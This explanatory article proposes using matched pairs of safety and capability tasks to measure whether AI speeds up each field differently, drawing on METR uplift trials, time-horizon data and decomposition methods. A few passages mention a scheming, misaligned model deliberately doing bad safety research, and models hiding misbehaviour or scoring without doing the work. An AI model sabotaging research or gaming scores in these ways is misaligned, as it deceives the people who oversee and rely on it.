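# Matched pairs of safety and capability research tasks for comparing AI speedup

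## Research speedup and the reason for comparing tasks in pairs

Matched-pair comparison is a way to test whether AI tools speed up AI safety research as much as they speed up AI capability research. A researcher pairs a safety task with a capability task of similar length, difficulty and structure, then measures how much AI help shortens each. AI companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments, so the result bears on whether work to make AI systems safe can keep up with work to make them more capable. No one appears to have published a study built on such pairs. The nearest evidence comes from trials that time people with and without AI, and from tests of what AI models can complete by themselves.

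Speedup here means the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, with both results meeting the same standard. A task that takes six hours without AI and three with it has a speedup of 2. A speedup of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a speedup below 1 means that it slowed the person down. The standard has to be the same because people who use AI often produce something different, so part of a time difference can come from a difference in quality. When METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, timed software developers with and without AI, some developers reported that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions.

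### Safety tasks and capability tasks

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast companies should develop AI, describes capability research as training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. It describes safety research as making models less likely to cause harm through alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended), interpretability (studying a model's inner workings), and testing models.

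Single tasks can be divided in the same way. A capability task is a research or engineering task whose stated aim is to make AI systems perform better or run more cheaply. Examples are shortening the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) and choosing training data that raises a model's score on a set of mathematics problems. A safety task is a research task whose stated aim is to make AI systems safer, better understood or easier to oversee. Examples are reducing how often a model deceives its users without making it worse at other things, and working out which internal components of a model are active when it refuses a dangerous request.

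The definitions classify research by stated aim because the methods overlap so much. Three of the four examples could involve a researcher fine-tuning a model and measuring its score. One can record an aim before work starts, which makes the label hard to adjust afterwards. But the label gives little information about what the researcher will do, and this is most of the difficulty in comparing the two fields.

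### Two things that studies measure

Some studies measure speedup by timing people. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they already meant to do, randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and had the developers record how long they took. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), a speedup factor of about 0.84. A second round began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first round took 18% less time when AI was allowed, a speedup factor of about 1.2, and the newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, and METR considers the second round an unreliable guide to the size of the effect.

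A newer design gives every participant the same task. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up the fine-tuning script mentioned above. People working with Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, needed about 4.4 hours to reach what people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a ratio of 1.8. Since everyone had AI help, that ratio compares the two models and doesn't measure speedup over working without AI.

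Other studies measure how often an agent working alone finishes tasks that take people a known amount of time. An agent is an AI model that works over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a terminal. METR summarises such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR (2026), a note on the limits of this measure, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The horizon describes how much human labour the agent replaces, not how long it runs, and agents that succeed are usually much faster than people.

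It is tempting to read a speedup off a time horizon: if an agent can do half of all four-hour tasks, surely it halves the work. The missing quantity is the human time that goes into using the agent. Suppose a person spends time p instructing the agent and time c checking its result, and does the task by hand, in time T, whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability q, the average speedup is

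$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T}{p + c + (1-q)\,T}$$

In an invented example, a task takes a person four hours, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and writing the agent's instructions takes twenty minutes. If checking the agent's work takes ten minutes, the person spends 150 minutes on average instead of 240, a speedup of 1.6. With the same agent and success rate, a two-hour check raises the average to 260 minutes and lowers the speedup to about 0.9, so the person would be faster on average without the agent. The formula also tends to overstate the speedup, because it assumes that checking catches every error and that the person has something useful to do while the agent runs.

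METR's note makes the same point about real data. Turning horizons into research speedup would require recording how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, which takes something like screen recordings or detailed software logs. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation, because agents that attempt harder work probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure then takes people longer to fix.

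A speedup also can't be converted into a success rate. A person can get a large speedup on a task that no agent could finish alone, by giving the agent the dull parts and doing the hard ones themselves. So a speedup of 1.6 could come from an agent that completes half of the tasks alone or from one that completes none. A comparison of safety and capability work has to use the same kind of measurement for both.

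### Why the ratio between the fields matters

If AI shortened every research task by the same factor, safety and capability work would keep their relative positions. The worry is that capability work will speed up first, producing stronger models that speed up research on their successors, while safety research continues at closer to its old pace. Safety also starts from a small base. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many by 2025, still a small fraction of AI research overall. In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the fear as humanity getting "left in the dust". The problem is somewhat urgent because METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was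 running, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because its progress is harder to measure. For instance, it is difficult to know whether a safety technique has worked on an AI system that hides its misbehaviour, whereas it is easy to check whether a script runs faster.

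Some hope instead that the same automation will help safety research. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hopes for a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and more trustworthy at it. He considers this a much easier goal than aligning a system smarter than people.

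Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception. On deception, the agents improved models' scores on safety benchmarks while preserving their capabilities, and the best method kept working on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers. Methods were scored by how much of the gap between a baseline and perfect performance they closed. The result is striking for safety tasks that have such a score, but it is much weaker evidence about safety tasks that don't. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) lists resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) among the problems that yield an easily checked number. The post's example of a problem that is hard to measure this way is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

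*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher's post on the same forum, gives a different argument for the hope. The researcher used to think that tenfold speedups in safety research would need AI so capable that the risk of it seizing control would be very high. The post argues that good ideas are still the bottleneck, but that people testing their ideas lose a lot of thinking time to chores that moderately capable agents could do. This is one person's estimate from one line of research, but if the observation holds more widely, it weakens the inference that AI will hardly speed up safety research because the research depends on ideas.

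People on both sides expect AI to speed up safety research to some degree. They disagree about how that speedup will compare with the one in capability research, and this comparison could be measured.

### The missing data and three proposals for collecting it

Hardly anyone has measured whether AI speeds up safety and capability research by different amounts. Chan and colleagues, several of them from the research organisation GovAI, reviewed what is known about the automation of AI research and found little data about its consequences. One of their two examples of what remains unclear is whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. They propose fourteen metrics for tracking automation and advise companies to use three of them to compare progress in automating safety and capability research.

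Metric 1 is the performance of AI systems on evaluations of research work, such as replicating machine learning papers. Some tasks matter more to safety research than to capability research, so scores on different task types could show one field pulling ahead. Collecting these scores takes little extra work because companies already publish benchmark results. But existing evaluations mostly cover software engineering, and Chan and colleagues ask for more of them on work closer to safety, such as interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). They also warn that evaluations drawn from public sources may have leaked into training data, that results shift with the software set up around the model, and that the performance of agents working alone may not reflect that of researchers working with AI. frmsaul similarly notes that benchmarks for AI-driven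 capability research exist, and asks the safety community to build more of its own and take them more seriously.

Metric 2 addresses that last weakness through trials in which people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI attempt the same research tasks. The teams of people and AI follow preset rules about who reviews, redirects or takes over. These trials come closest to measuring speedup as defined above, if the organisers record time as well as quality. They are also expensive because they require skilled machine learning researchers, and their results depend on the participants' expertise.

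Metric 6 replaces the trial with a staff survey. Researchers report how much faster AI makes them at tasks such as coding, designing experiments and analysing data, and the company compares the answers across teams, such as safety and pre-training. A survey takes few resources and can cover work that no benchmark does. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers may overestimate the speedup when AI tools are new to them and underestimate it once they are used to them. They add that researchers may stop counting tasks they have handed over completely, which would leave the largest gains out of their answers. METR also found in its earlier study that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable.

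### Two samples, many differences

Suppose a company carried out all three proposals and found a larger speedup on capability tasks. It would still not know why, because the two samples of tasks would differ not only in field but also in length, how precise the goals were, how easy the results were to check, and who did the work. Any of these other differences could change the speedup even if the field had no effect. Chan and colleagues note that the gap measured by their second metric probably depends on which tasks the organisers choose, since well-defined tasks that split into parallel parts favour agents working alone, while long, ambiguous ones favour collaboration. Task selection can also bias results unintentionally. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in METR's later study said they held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks with the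 largest speedups. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of a recent rise in its agents' success rate may reflect changes in what researchers delegate to them. In the same data, agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems, the software that runs finished models.

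Suppose AI gives a speedup of 3 on any task with an automatic scorer and 1.5 on any task without one, in both safety and capability research. A sample of ten capability tasks, eight of them with scorers, then has an average speedup of 2.7. A sample of ten safety tasks, two of them with scorers, has an average of 1.8. The capability average is 1.5 times the safety average, even though AI speeds up safety and capability tasks of the same type equally.

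The remedy is to compare tasks in matched pairs. Each pair has one safety task and one capability task, chosen or written to be alike in a list of properties drawn up beforehand. In a hypothetical example, the safety task is to cut the success rate of 200 known jailbreak prompts against a small model, and the capability task is to raise the same model's score on 200 mathematics problems. In both, the researcher must fine-tune the model using the same code and hardware allowance, without lowering its score on a third, general test. If AI helps much more with the mathematics task, the difference cannot be due to the presence of a scorer or the size of the computing budget.

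A confound is a property that affects speedup and is distributed differently in the two samples. Four confounds need particular care here. Verifiability is how easily and reliably one can tell whether a task was done well. Domain familiarity is how much the person already knows about the subject, code and tools. Training-data coverage is how much similar material was in the model's training data. Compute intensity is how much of the task consists of waiting for machines, and on what hardware.

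## What a paired comparison estimates

A matched-pair study estimates the speedup gap, which is the speedup on capability tasks divided by the speedup on safety tasks. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the tasks, because what the ratio measures depends on which tasks are sampled.

### From four times to one number

Each pair needs four measured times:

| | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
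| Capability task | $C_0$ | $C_1$ |
| Safety task | $S_0$ | $S_1$ |

The log speedup of a task is the natural logarithm of its time without AI divided by its time with AI. For pair $i$, the within-pair difference is the log speedup of the capability task minus that of the safety task:

$$d_i = \ln\frac{C_{0,i}}{C_{1,i}} - \ln\frac{S_{0,i}}{S_{1,i}}$$

The researcher averages these differences over all $n$ pairs and takes the exponential of the average to get the speedup gap $G$:

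$$G = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\right)$$

Suppose AI cuts a capability task from six hours to two and its paired safety task from six hours to four. The speedups are 3 and 1.5, and their natural logs are 1.10 and 0.41, which differ by 0.69. Exponentiating that difference gives 2, so the speedup was twice as large on the capability task.

Logs are needed because ratios don't average sensibly. Suppose the capability speedup is twice the safety speedup in one pair and half of it in another. The evidence is evenly balanced, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which seems to favour capability work. Dividing safety by capability instead also gives an average of 1.25, which then seems to favour safety. The logs are 0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero and give a gap of 1, meaning equal speedups, in either direction. Comparing hours saved would be even worse. An AI tool that cuts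 a one-hour task to 15 minutes saves 45 minutes, and one that cuts a 32-hour task to 25.6 hours saves more than six hours, although the first speedup is 4 and the second is only 1.25.

Taking logs also limits the influence of a few very slow attempts. People's times on the same kind of task vary so much that, in METR's time horizon data, using arithmetic instead of geometric means would raise the averages by about 25%.

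However, an average of logs describes the typical task, not the total number of hours. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the METR trial that found a 19% slowdown, fitted a regression to the logarithm of each task's completion time. The exponential of the AI coefficient equals the ratio of average times only if the scatter around the regression line is the same with and without AI. The scatter can differ if AI finishes some tasks almost immediately and wastes hours on others. If, for example, log times were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 without AI and 1.0 with it, a typical speedup of 2 would correspond to a speedup of only about 1.4 in average hours. Becker and colleagues also calculated a plain ratio of mean times and got a similar result, so the problem was probably small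 in their data. A paired study could easily run the same check.

### Who fills the four cells

One person can't supply both the with-AI and without-AI times for the same task. Someone who has already made a training script faster knows which change worked, and would repeat the job in a fraction of the time with or without AI. The measured speedup is therefore too high if they worked without AI first and too low if they worked with AI first.

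So each task needs at least two people, and people work at different speeds. Careful assignment removes much of this difference from the gap. Suppose Ana generally takes twice as long as Ben, and the true speedups are 3 on the capability task and 1.5 on the safety task. If Ana does both tasks without AI and Ben does both with it, the measured speedups are 6 and 3. Both are twice the true value, but the gap is still 2. If Ana does the capability task without AI and the safety task with it, while Ben does the reverse, the measured speedups are 6 and 0.75, and the gap is 8. Swapping their roles on a second, similar pair would give a gap of 0.5, and the geometric mean of 8 and 0.5 is again 2. These assignments don't correct for a person who is fast in one field and slow in the other.

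Becker and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each of their 246 tasks to one developer, who did it either with AI or without. This design can't measure the speedup on a single task, so they estimated it by comparing averages over many tasks. The developers had to list their tasks before the random assignment, because AI can change what counts as a task, for instance if it leads people to split one piece of work into several smaller ones.

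To compare subgroups, such as developers with and without earlier experience of the code editor Cursor, they added an interaction term to the regression:

$$\ln T = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{AI} + \beta_2 X + \beta_3\,(\text{AI}\times X) + \delta \ln F + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the time taken, AI is 1 if the developer may use AI, $X$ indicates the subgroup, and $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which serves as a measure of difficulty. If $X$ is 1 for safety tasks and 0 for capability tasks, $\exp(\beta_3)$ is the speedup gap. A paired study can use the same equation with a separate constant for each pair in place of $\alpha$. This design takes half as much labour per task as filling all the cells, but it is noisier and needs more pairs.

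### A gap produced by task length alone

Suppose AI gives the same speedup to safety and capability tasks of the same length, and the speedup falls as tasks get longer.

| Task length | Speedup in both fields | Share of capability sample | Share of safety sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 70% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 1.25 | 10% | 70% |

The geometric mean speedup of the capability sample is

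$$\exp(0.7\ln 4 + 0.2\ln 2 + 0.1\ln 1.25) \approx 3.1$$

and that of the safety sample is

$$\exp(0.1\ln 4 + 0.2\ln 2 + 0.7\ln 1.25) \approx 1.5$$

The apparent gap is 2, although there is no gap at any length. Pairing each capability task with a safety task of the same length makes every within-pair difference zero, and the gap becomes 1. (Pairing on rough time estimates would remove only part of the false gap, since a task labelled as eight hours may really take twenty.)

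Differences in task length can also hide a real gap in speedup. If AI sped up capability tasks twice as much as safety tasks at every length, but the capability sample contained the long tasks and the safety sample the short ones, both average speedups would be about 3.1.

Whether the gap of 2 is a mistake depends on where the samples came from. If the researcher happened to pick short capability tasks, the gap is an accident of sampling. But if safety research does consist mostly of long tasks, then AI shortens the typical safety task less than the typical capability task, and people waiting for results from both fields would notice the difference.

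### Matching a property or leaving it in

The same ambiguity affects every property that differs between the fields, such as verifiability, which is probably lower in safety research. Pairing tasks of equal verifiability tests whether the field label itself makes a task harder to speed up. If verifiability instead differs within pairs as it does in real work, the comparison tests whether AI speeds up safety research, as people practise it, less than it speeds up capability research.

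The two answers are linked by an identity. Let $x$ stand for a type of task, for example one of a given length or verifiability. Let $c(x)$ and $s(x)$ be the mean log speedups on capability and safety tasks of that type, and let $p_C(x)$ and $p_S(x)$ be the shares of each field's tasks that are of that type. Then the log of the gap as practised is

$$\ln G_{\text{practised}} = \sum_x p_S(x)\,[c(x) - s(x)] + \sum_x c(x)\,[p_C(x) - p_S(x)]$$

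A matched comparison estimates the left-hand sum, provided that the pairs have the same mix of task types as safety research. The right-hand sum is the part of the gap that comes from the fields having different mixes of tasks. In the task-length example, the left-hand sum is zero and the right-hand sum is the whole gap, ln 2.

Social scientists call this split a Kitagawa–Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition and use it on differences such as the wage gap between men and women. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) points out that these decompositions are not designed to answer causal questions, and distinguishes three ways an intermediate factor can produce a difference between groups. For research tasks, this means that tasks without a scorer may be more common in safety research, that the lack of a scorer may reduce speedup more there than in capability research, and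 that in one field the tasks without a scorer may be the ones where a scorer would help most. So a matched gap of 1 wouldn't prove that writing scorers for safety tasks would give safety research the same speedup as capability research.

Official pay statistics involve a similar choice. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes an unadjusted gender pay gap, which it describes as measuring something broader than equal pay for equal work. The figure includes differences in pay that arise because men and women work in different occupations and sectors. The unadjusted gap corresponds to the gap as practised and the gap in pay for equal work to the matched gap, and neither is a corrected version of the other.

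Health researchers have debated this choice at greater length. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls a variable "allowable" if a researcher may fairly adjust for it when measuring a difference between groups. When comparing how doctors treat black and white patients, most researchers would adjust for medical condition but not for income, since income shouldn't decide who gets treatment. Jackson argues that choosing the allowable variables is a judgement about values and purpose, which statistics can't settle. Fairness matters less when comparing research fields, but the choice still depends on the purpose of the comparison.

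One of his examples is ranking clinics by how well their patients' blood pressure is controlled. Without adjustment for how ill the patients are, clinics that serve sicker people score worse and may start to avoid complicated cases. A company that ranked its teams by raw AI speedup would create the same incentive. A safety team could raise its measured speedup by dropping the problems that are hard to check, which are often the ones that matter most.

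A company deciding how many people and how much computing power to give its safety teams needs to know the gap as practised, and so does a government trying to judge whether safeguards will arrive before the capabilities they are meant for. Neither decision depends on whether safety work lags because it is safety work or because it is hard to check. Chan and colleagues mention both kinds of decision as reasons to collect data on automation.

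The matched gap is useful to people who want to narrow the difference in speedup. Suppose a study finds a gap of 2 between safety and capability tasks as practised, and a gap of 1 after matching them on length and verifiability. Splitting safety problems into shorter tasks with clear scores then looks like a promising way to speed them up, although only an experiment could confirm it. If the gap stays at 2 after matching, the cause must be something more specific to safety research. For example, the model may refuse to help with jailbreak prompts, or may have seen little safety research in training. In either case, new scorers would help little.

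A study should report both figures, partly for the two audiences and partly because matched pairs exist only where the fields overlap. Jackson notes the same limit in health data, where adjustment fails if one group contains no one comparable to the people in the other. A proof that a certain training method can't produce a deceptive model has no obvious counterpart in capability work with equally unclear feedback. As a researcher matches on more properties, more such tasks drop out of the matched gap, though the gap as practised still includes them, and the matched gap comes to describe an unusual subset of safety research.

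### A forecast built from seven factors

No one has measured which properties cause the difference, but an informal forecast posted online for comment lists candidates. The forecaster asked in what order ten areas of AI research would reach a tenfold speedup, meaning ten years of progress in one year. His five safety areas were interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check), AI control (preventing harm from a model that may be working against its users) and tests for dangerous capabilities. His five capability areas were pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, the software that turns models into agents, and the efficiency of training and running models.

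He scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning easiest to speed up, and combined his own scores with ratings from three AI models. The overall weighted averages were 6.45 for capability research and 5.21 for safety research. The table below averages his scores within each field and shows how much each factor adds to the 1.24-point difference.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average | Contribution to capability lead |
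|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

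Five factors favour capability research, task length is neutral, and only compute favours safety research. The forecaster thinks capability research, especially on pre-training, depends on large experiments, so extra labour speeds it up less. Three of the five safety areas score higher than pre-training algorithms.

His conclusions are sensitive to the weights, as he warns. Feedback quality and compute carry the same weight and nearly cancel out. Leaving feedback quality out of the average shrinks the capability lead to less than 0.1 points, and leaving out compute increases it to about 3.2. Safety research moves ahead if the weight on compute rises from 2.5 to more than about 5.4. Dropping the risk from scheming AI, the possibility that a misaligned model deliberately does bad safety research, hardly changes the result because the forecaster gave it a low weight.

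The scores measure how easy an area looks to automate, so a lead of 1.24 points doesn't translate into any particular speedup gap. They also can't show an effect of the field label, because two areas with the same seven scores get the same total by construction. The whole predicted difference therefore comes from the mix of tasks. If the forecast is roughly right, a study that matched only on feedback quality would find almost no gap, and one that matched only on compute would find a larger gap than exists in practice. The choice of what to match on could therefore determine the result.

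Pairs of tasks can be matched on five of the seven factors. Task length, feedback quality, compute and the balance of insight and engineering are properties of tasks, and training data can be matched with more effort. Companies' incentive to automate and the risk from a scheming model can't be matched, because they aren't properties of tasks. Task times measured with a given AI tool include whatever effect these two factors have already had on the tool.

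Judging by the scores, the fields also overlap little. On feedback quality, the highest-scoring safety area gets 4.4 and the lowest-scoring capability area gets 6.0. Individual tasks vary much more than area averages, so matched pairs should still exist, but many would combine an unusually checkable safety task with an unusually vague capability task.

One reader of the forecast pointed out that when an AI can do tasks lasting a week, testing whether a new version is better also takes weeks, so feedback in capability research may get slower. This doesn't apply to efficiency research, which holds the model's ability constant, or to pre-training, where a quick measure of how well the model predicts text already exists. Another reader objected that the capability areas are all based on today's language models, and that a new approach might need as much insight as safety research does. The forecaster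 agreed that his estimates would be much less relevant in that case.

### The researcher who expected large safety speedups

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* reports the opposite expectation, based on experience with parameter decomposition, an interpretability method that breaks a network's weights into simpler parts. The team spent most of its time training small models with many different settings, inspecting the resulting charts, changing the training objective or the settings, and starting again. The researcher proposed having a fleet of agents run this loop while people reviewed a selection of the results and chose what to explore next. After 6 to 12 months of improvements in tooling, and with no improvement in the AI models themselves, the researcher expected progress to be three to five times as fast as a year earlier. The researcher expected even larger speedups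 elsewhere in the field, since this work was more conceptual than most safety research.

Two months later, the same researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, the measures of success had become less clear, and more of the work was thinking hard about which variant to try.

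Neither number is a measurement, but the expected speedup roughly halved when feedback got worse and runs got longer, even though the team, research programme and field label stayed the same. This suggests that properties of the tasks can matter as much as any plausible difference between the fields. The forecaster scored interpretability as one of the areas least limited by compute, but even there, waiting for a three-hour run was enough to slow the loop down.

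### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People choose different tasks once they have AI, so the speedup depends on whose list of tasks the researcher uses. METR distinguishes three measures of what it calls uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the speedup on the work a person would have done before AI was available. Uplift on new tasks is the speedup on the work they choose when they know they can use AI. Uplift in value compares the worth of everything they produce. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define the two task-based measures as

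$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad U_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

where $t^0_j$ and $t^1_j$ are the times that task type $j$ takes without and with AI, and $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ are the numbers of such tasks that the person does before and after AI arrives. Under some simplifying assumptions, uplift in value lies between the two.

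In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change and does nothing for documents. The same work now takes six hours, an uplift of 1.33. But the engineer uses the spare time to make eight code changes instead of four, and this new mix of work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by a factor of 1.41. Uplift on the old tasks understates this gain because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has sped up, while uplift on the new tasks overstates it because it includes work that wasn't worth doing when it took longer.

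METR calls the extreme version of such work a "Cadillac task", something a person does only because AI has made it easy. One of the two economists gives the example of his personal apps, which he started building when an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each would once have taken him months, but he had never thought them worth that time, so the large speedup added little value.

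The ordering assumes that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, although it had slowed them down. METR accepts that such errors could reverse the ordering.

A paired study must therefore draw both lists of tasks from the same stage of AI use. In a second METR example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the uplifts are 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. If safety and capability research both matched this example, the true ratio of their uplifts would be 1. But a researcher who took capability tasks from a company's recent logs, and safety tasks from papers written before anyone used agents, would get a ratio of 3 divided by 1.67, or 1.8. This mistake would be easy to make because recent logs from AI companies mostly concern capability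 work and the best descriptions of safety tasks may be in older papers.

A second consequence is less obvious. Uplift on old tasks is a lower bound on uplift in value in each field, but the ratio of two lower bounds is not a lower bound on anything. The old-task gap can be larger or smaller than the gap in value. All that follows from METR's ordering is that the gap in value lies between

$$\frac{U_{\text{old}}^{C}}{U_{\text{new}}^{S}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{U_{\text{new}}^{C}}{U_{\text{old}}^{S}}$$

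where $C$ and $S$ stand for the two fields. For the two identical fields, that range runs from 0.56 to 1.8. A study that wants a tighter answer has to learn how people rearrange their work.

### Weighting the tasks

The gap formula counts every pair equally, so a one-hour task has as much influence as a 32-hour one. Equal weights suit questions about typical tasks, but questions about how fast a field moves call for weighting each kind of task by the working time it takes up. Hulten's theorem, an approximation from economics that Cunningham and Whitfill discuss, weights each log speedup by the time spent on that kind of task before AI. In the task-length example, the 32-hour tasks take up 58% of the capability hours and 93% of the safety hours. Weighting by time lowers the average speedup from 3.1 to 1.7 for capability and from 1.5 to 1.3 for safety, so the apparent gap shrinks from 2 to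 1.3.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used the share of time spent coding to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In the simplest model, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing else got faster, research output rose by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and he lists reasons why eight times as much code may not be nearly eight times as valuable, such as longer programs that do the same thing.

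In the same model, a gap can come from time shares alone. Suppose capability researchers spend 60% of their time coding and safety researchers 40%, and AI makes both groups eight times as fast at coding and no faster at anything else. The overall speedups are then 3.5 and 2.3, a gap of 1.5, even though every matched pair of coding tasks would show a gap of 1. To estimate the gap in practice, a study therefore needs to record how researchers in each field divide their hours, as well as time the matched pairs. Chan and colleagues propose collecting these records with time-tracking software, but note that someone would first have to build it and deal with the privacy concerns.

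## Measuring how long and how hard a task is

To pair tasks by length, a researcher needs to know how long each one takes a person without AI. The surest way to find out is to pay qualified people to do the task and time them. METR measured these human baseline times for HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), its collection of software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks for testing AI agents.

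### How METR timed people on HCAST

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 97 HCAST tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. METR timed professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices so reviewers could catch cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. METR paid them a bonus for finishing a task and another for finishing faster than other people. A task's baseline time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts.

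Before relying on a task, METR had someone complete it at least once to confirm that the instructions made it possible. Many of these trial runs were by its own staff, so it left them out of the baseline times. The trial runs missed many problems. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version of the larger suite that includes these tasks. It removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed 53 of the remaining 155, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could get the score without doing the work. The estimate of human time changed for 26 of the 53. Anyone building a paired study should expect to make similar repairs, and will need to time people again on any task whose instructions change.

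A baseline time also includes work that isn't part of the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Suppose a person spends five minutes of a ten-minute task reading the instructions, and AI halves only the other five. The measured speedup is 1.33, even though the work itself went twice as fast. If safety tasks need longer explanations than capability tasks, this alone would make their measured speedup lower. Using tasks of an hour or more makes the problem much smaller.

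The choice of whose work to time matters even more. On a few real coding problems from one of METR's projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its baseline times probably overstate how long an expert would need, since its participants know much less about each task than someone who does such work every day. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the sample of people is far too small and biased to support the conclusions others draw from it.

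### What happens to failed attempts

Of roughly 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks, 286 succeeded. METR dropped the failures, partly because it would have needed many more attempts to work out how the chance of success grows with time. It also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise. Its payment scheme encouraged some of these failures, because a contractor could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving to an easier task.

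Dropping failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. In an invented example, five people try a task. Three finish, in four, six and nine hours, and two give up after eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is six hours. But three of the five haven't finished after eight hours, so a typical person needs more than eight. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

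The standard alternative is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before every patient has recovered or died. It treats a failure after eight hours as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. This would lengthen METR's times, but it assumes the person would have finished eventually, which isn't true of someone who lacked the necessary knowledge.

Dropping failed attempts is a particular problem when measuring speedup, because AI can change who finishes. Suppose half the participants are fast and half are slow. Without AI, the fast ones finish a task in four hours and the slow ones fail. With AI, the fast ones finish in two hours and the slow ones in eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is four hours in both conditions, so the measured speedup is 1, although AI helped everyone. If people without AI fail more often on safety tasks, dropping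 failures would hide more of the speedup in safety research and create a false gap in favour of capability work.

A paired study can avoid most of this by paying people by the hour up to the same time limit on both tasks, so that no one gains by giving up. It should also record why people stopped, and report the success rate next to each time, because two tasks with a baseline time of six hours are not equally long if 95% of people finished one and 60% finished the other.

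### How accurate the cheaper substitutes are

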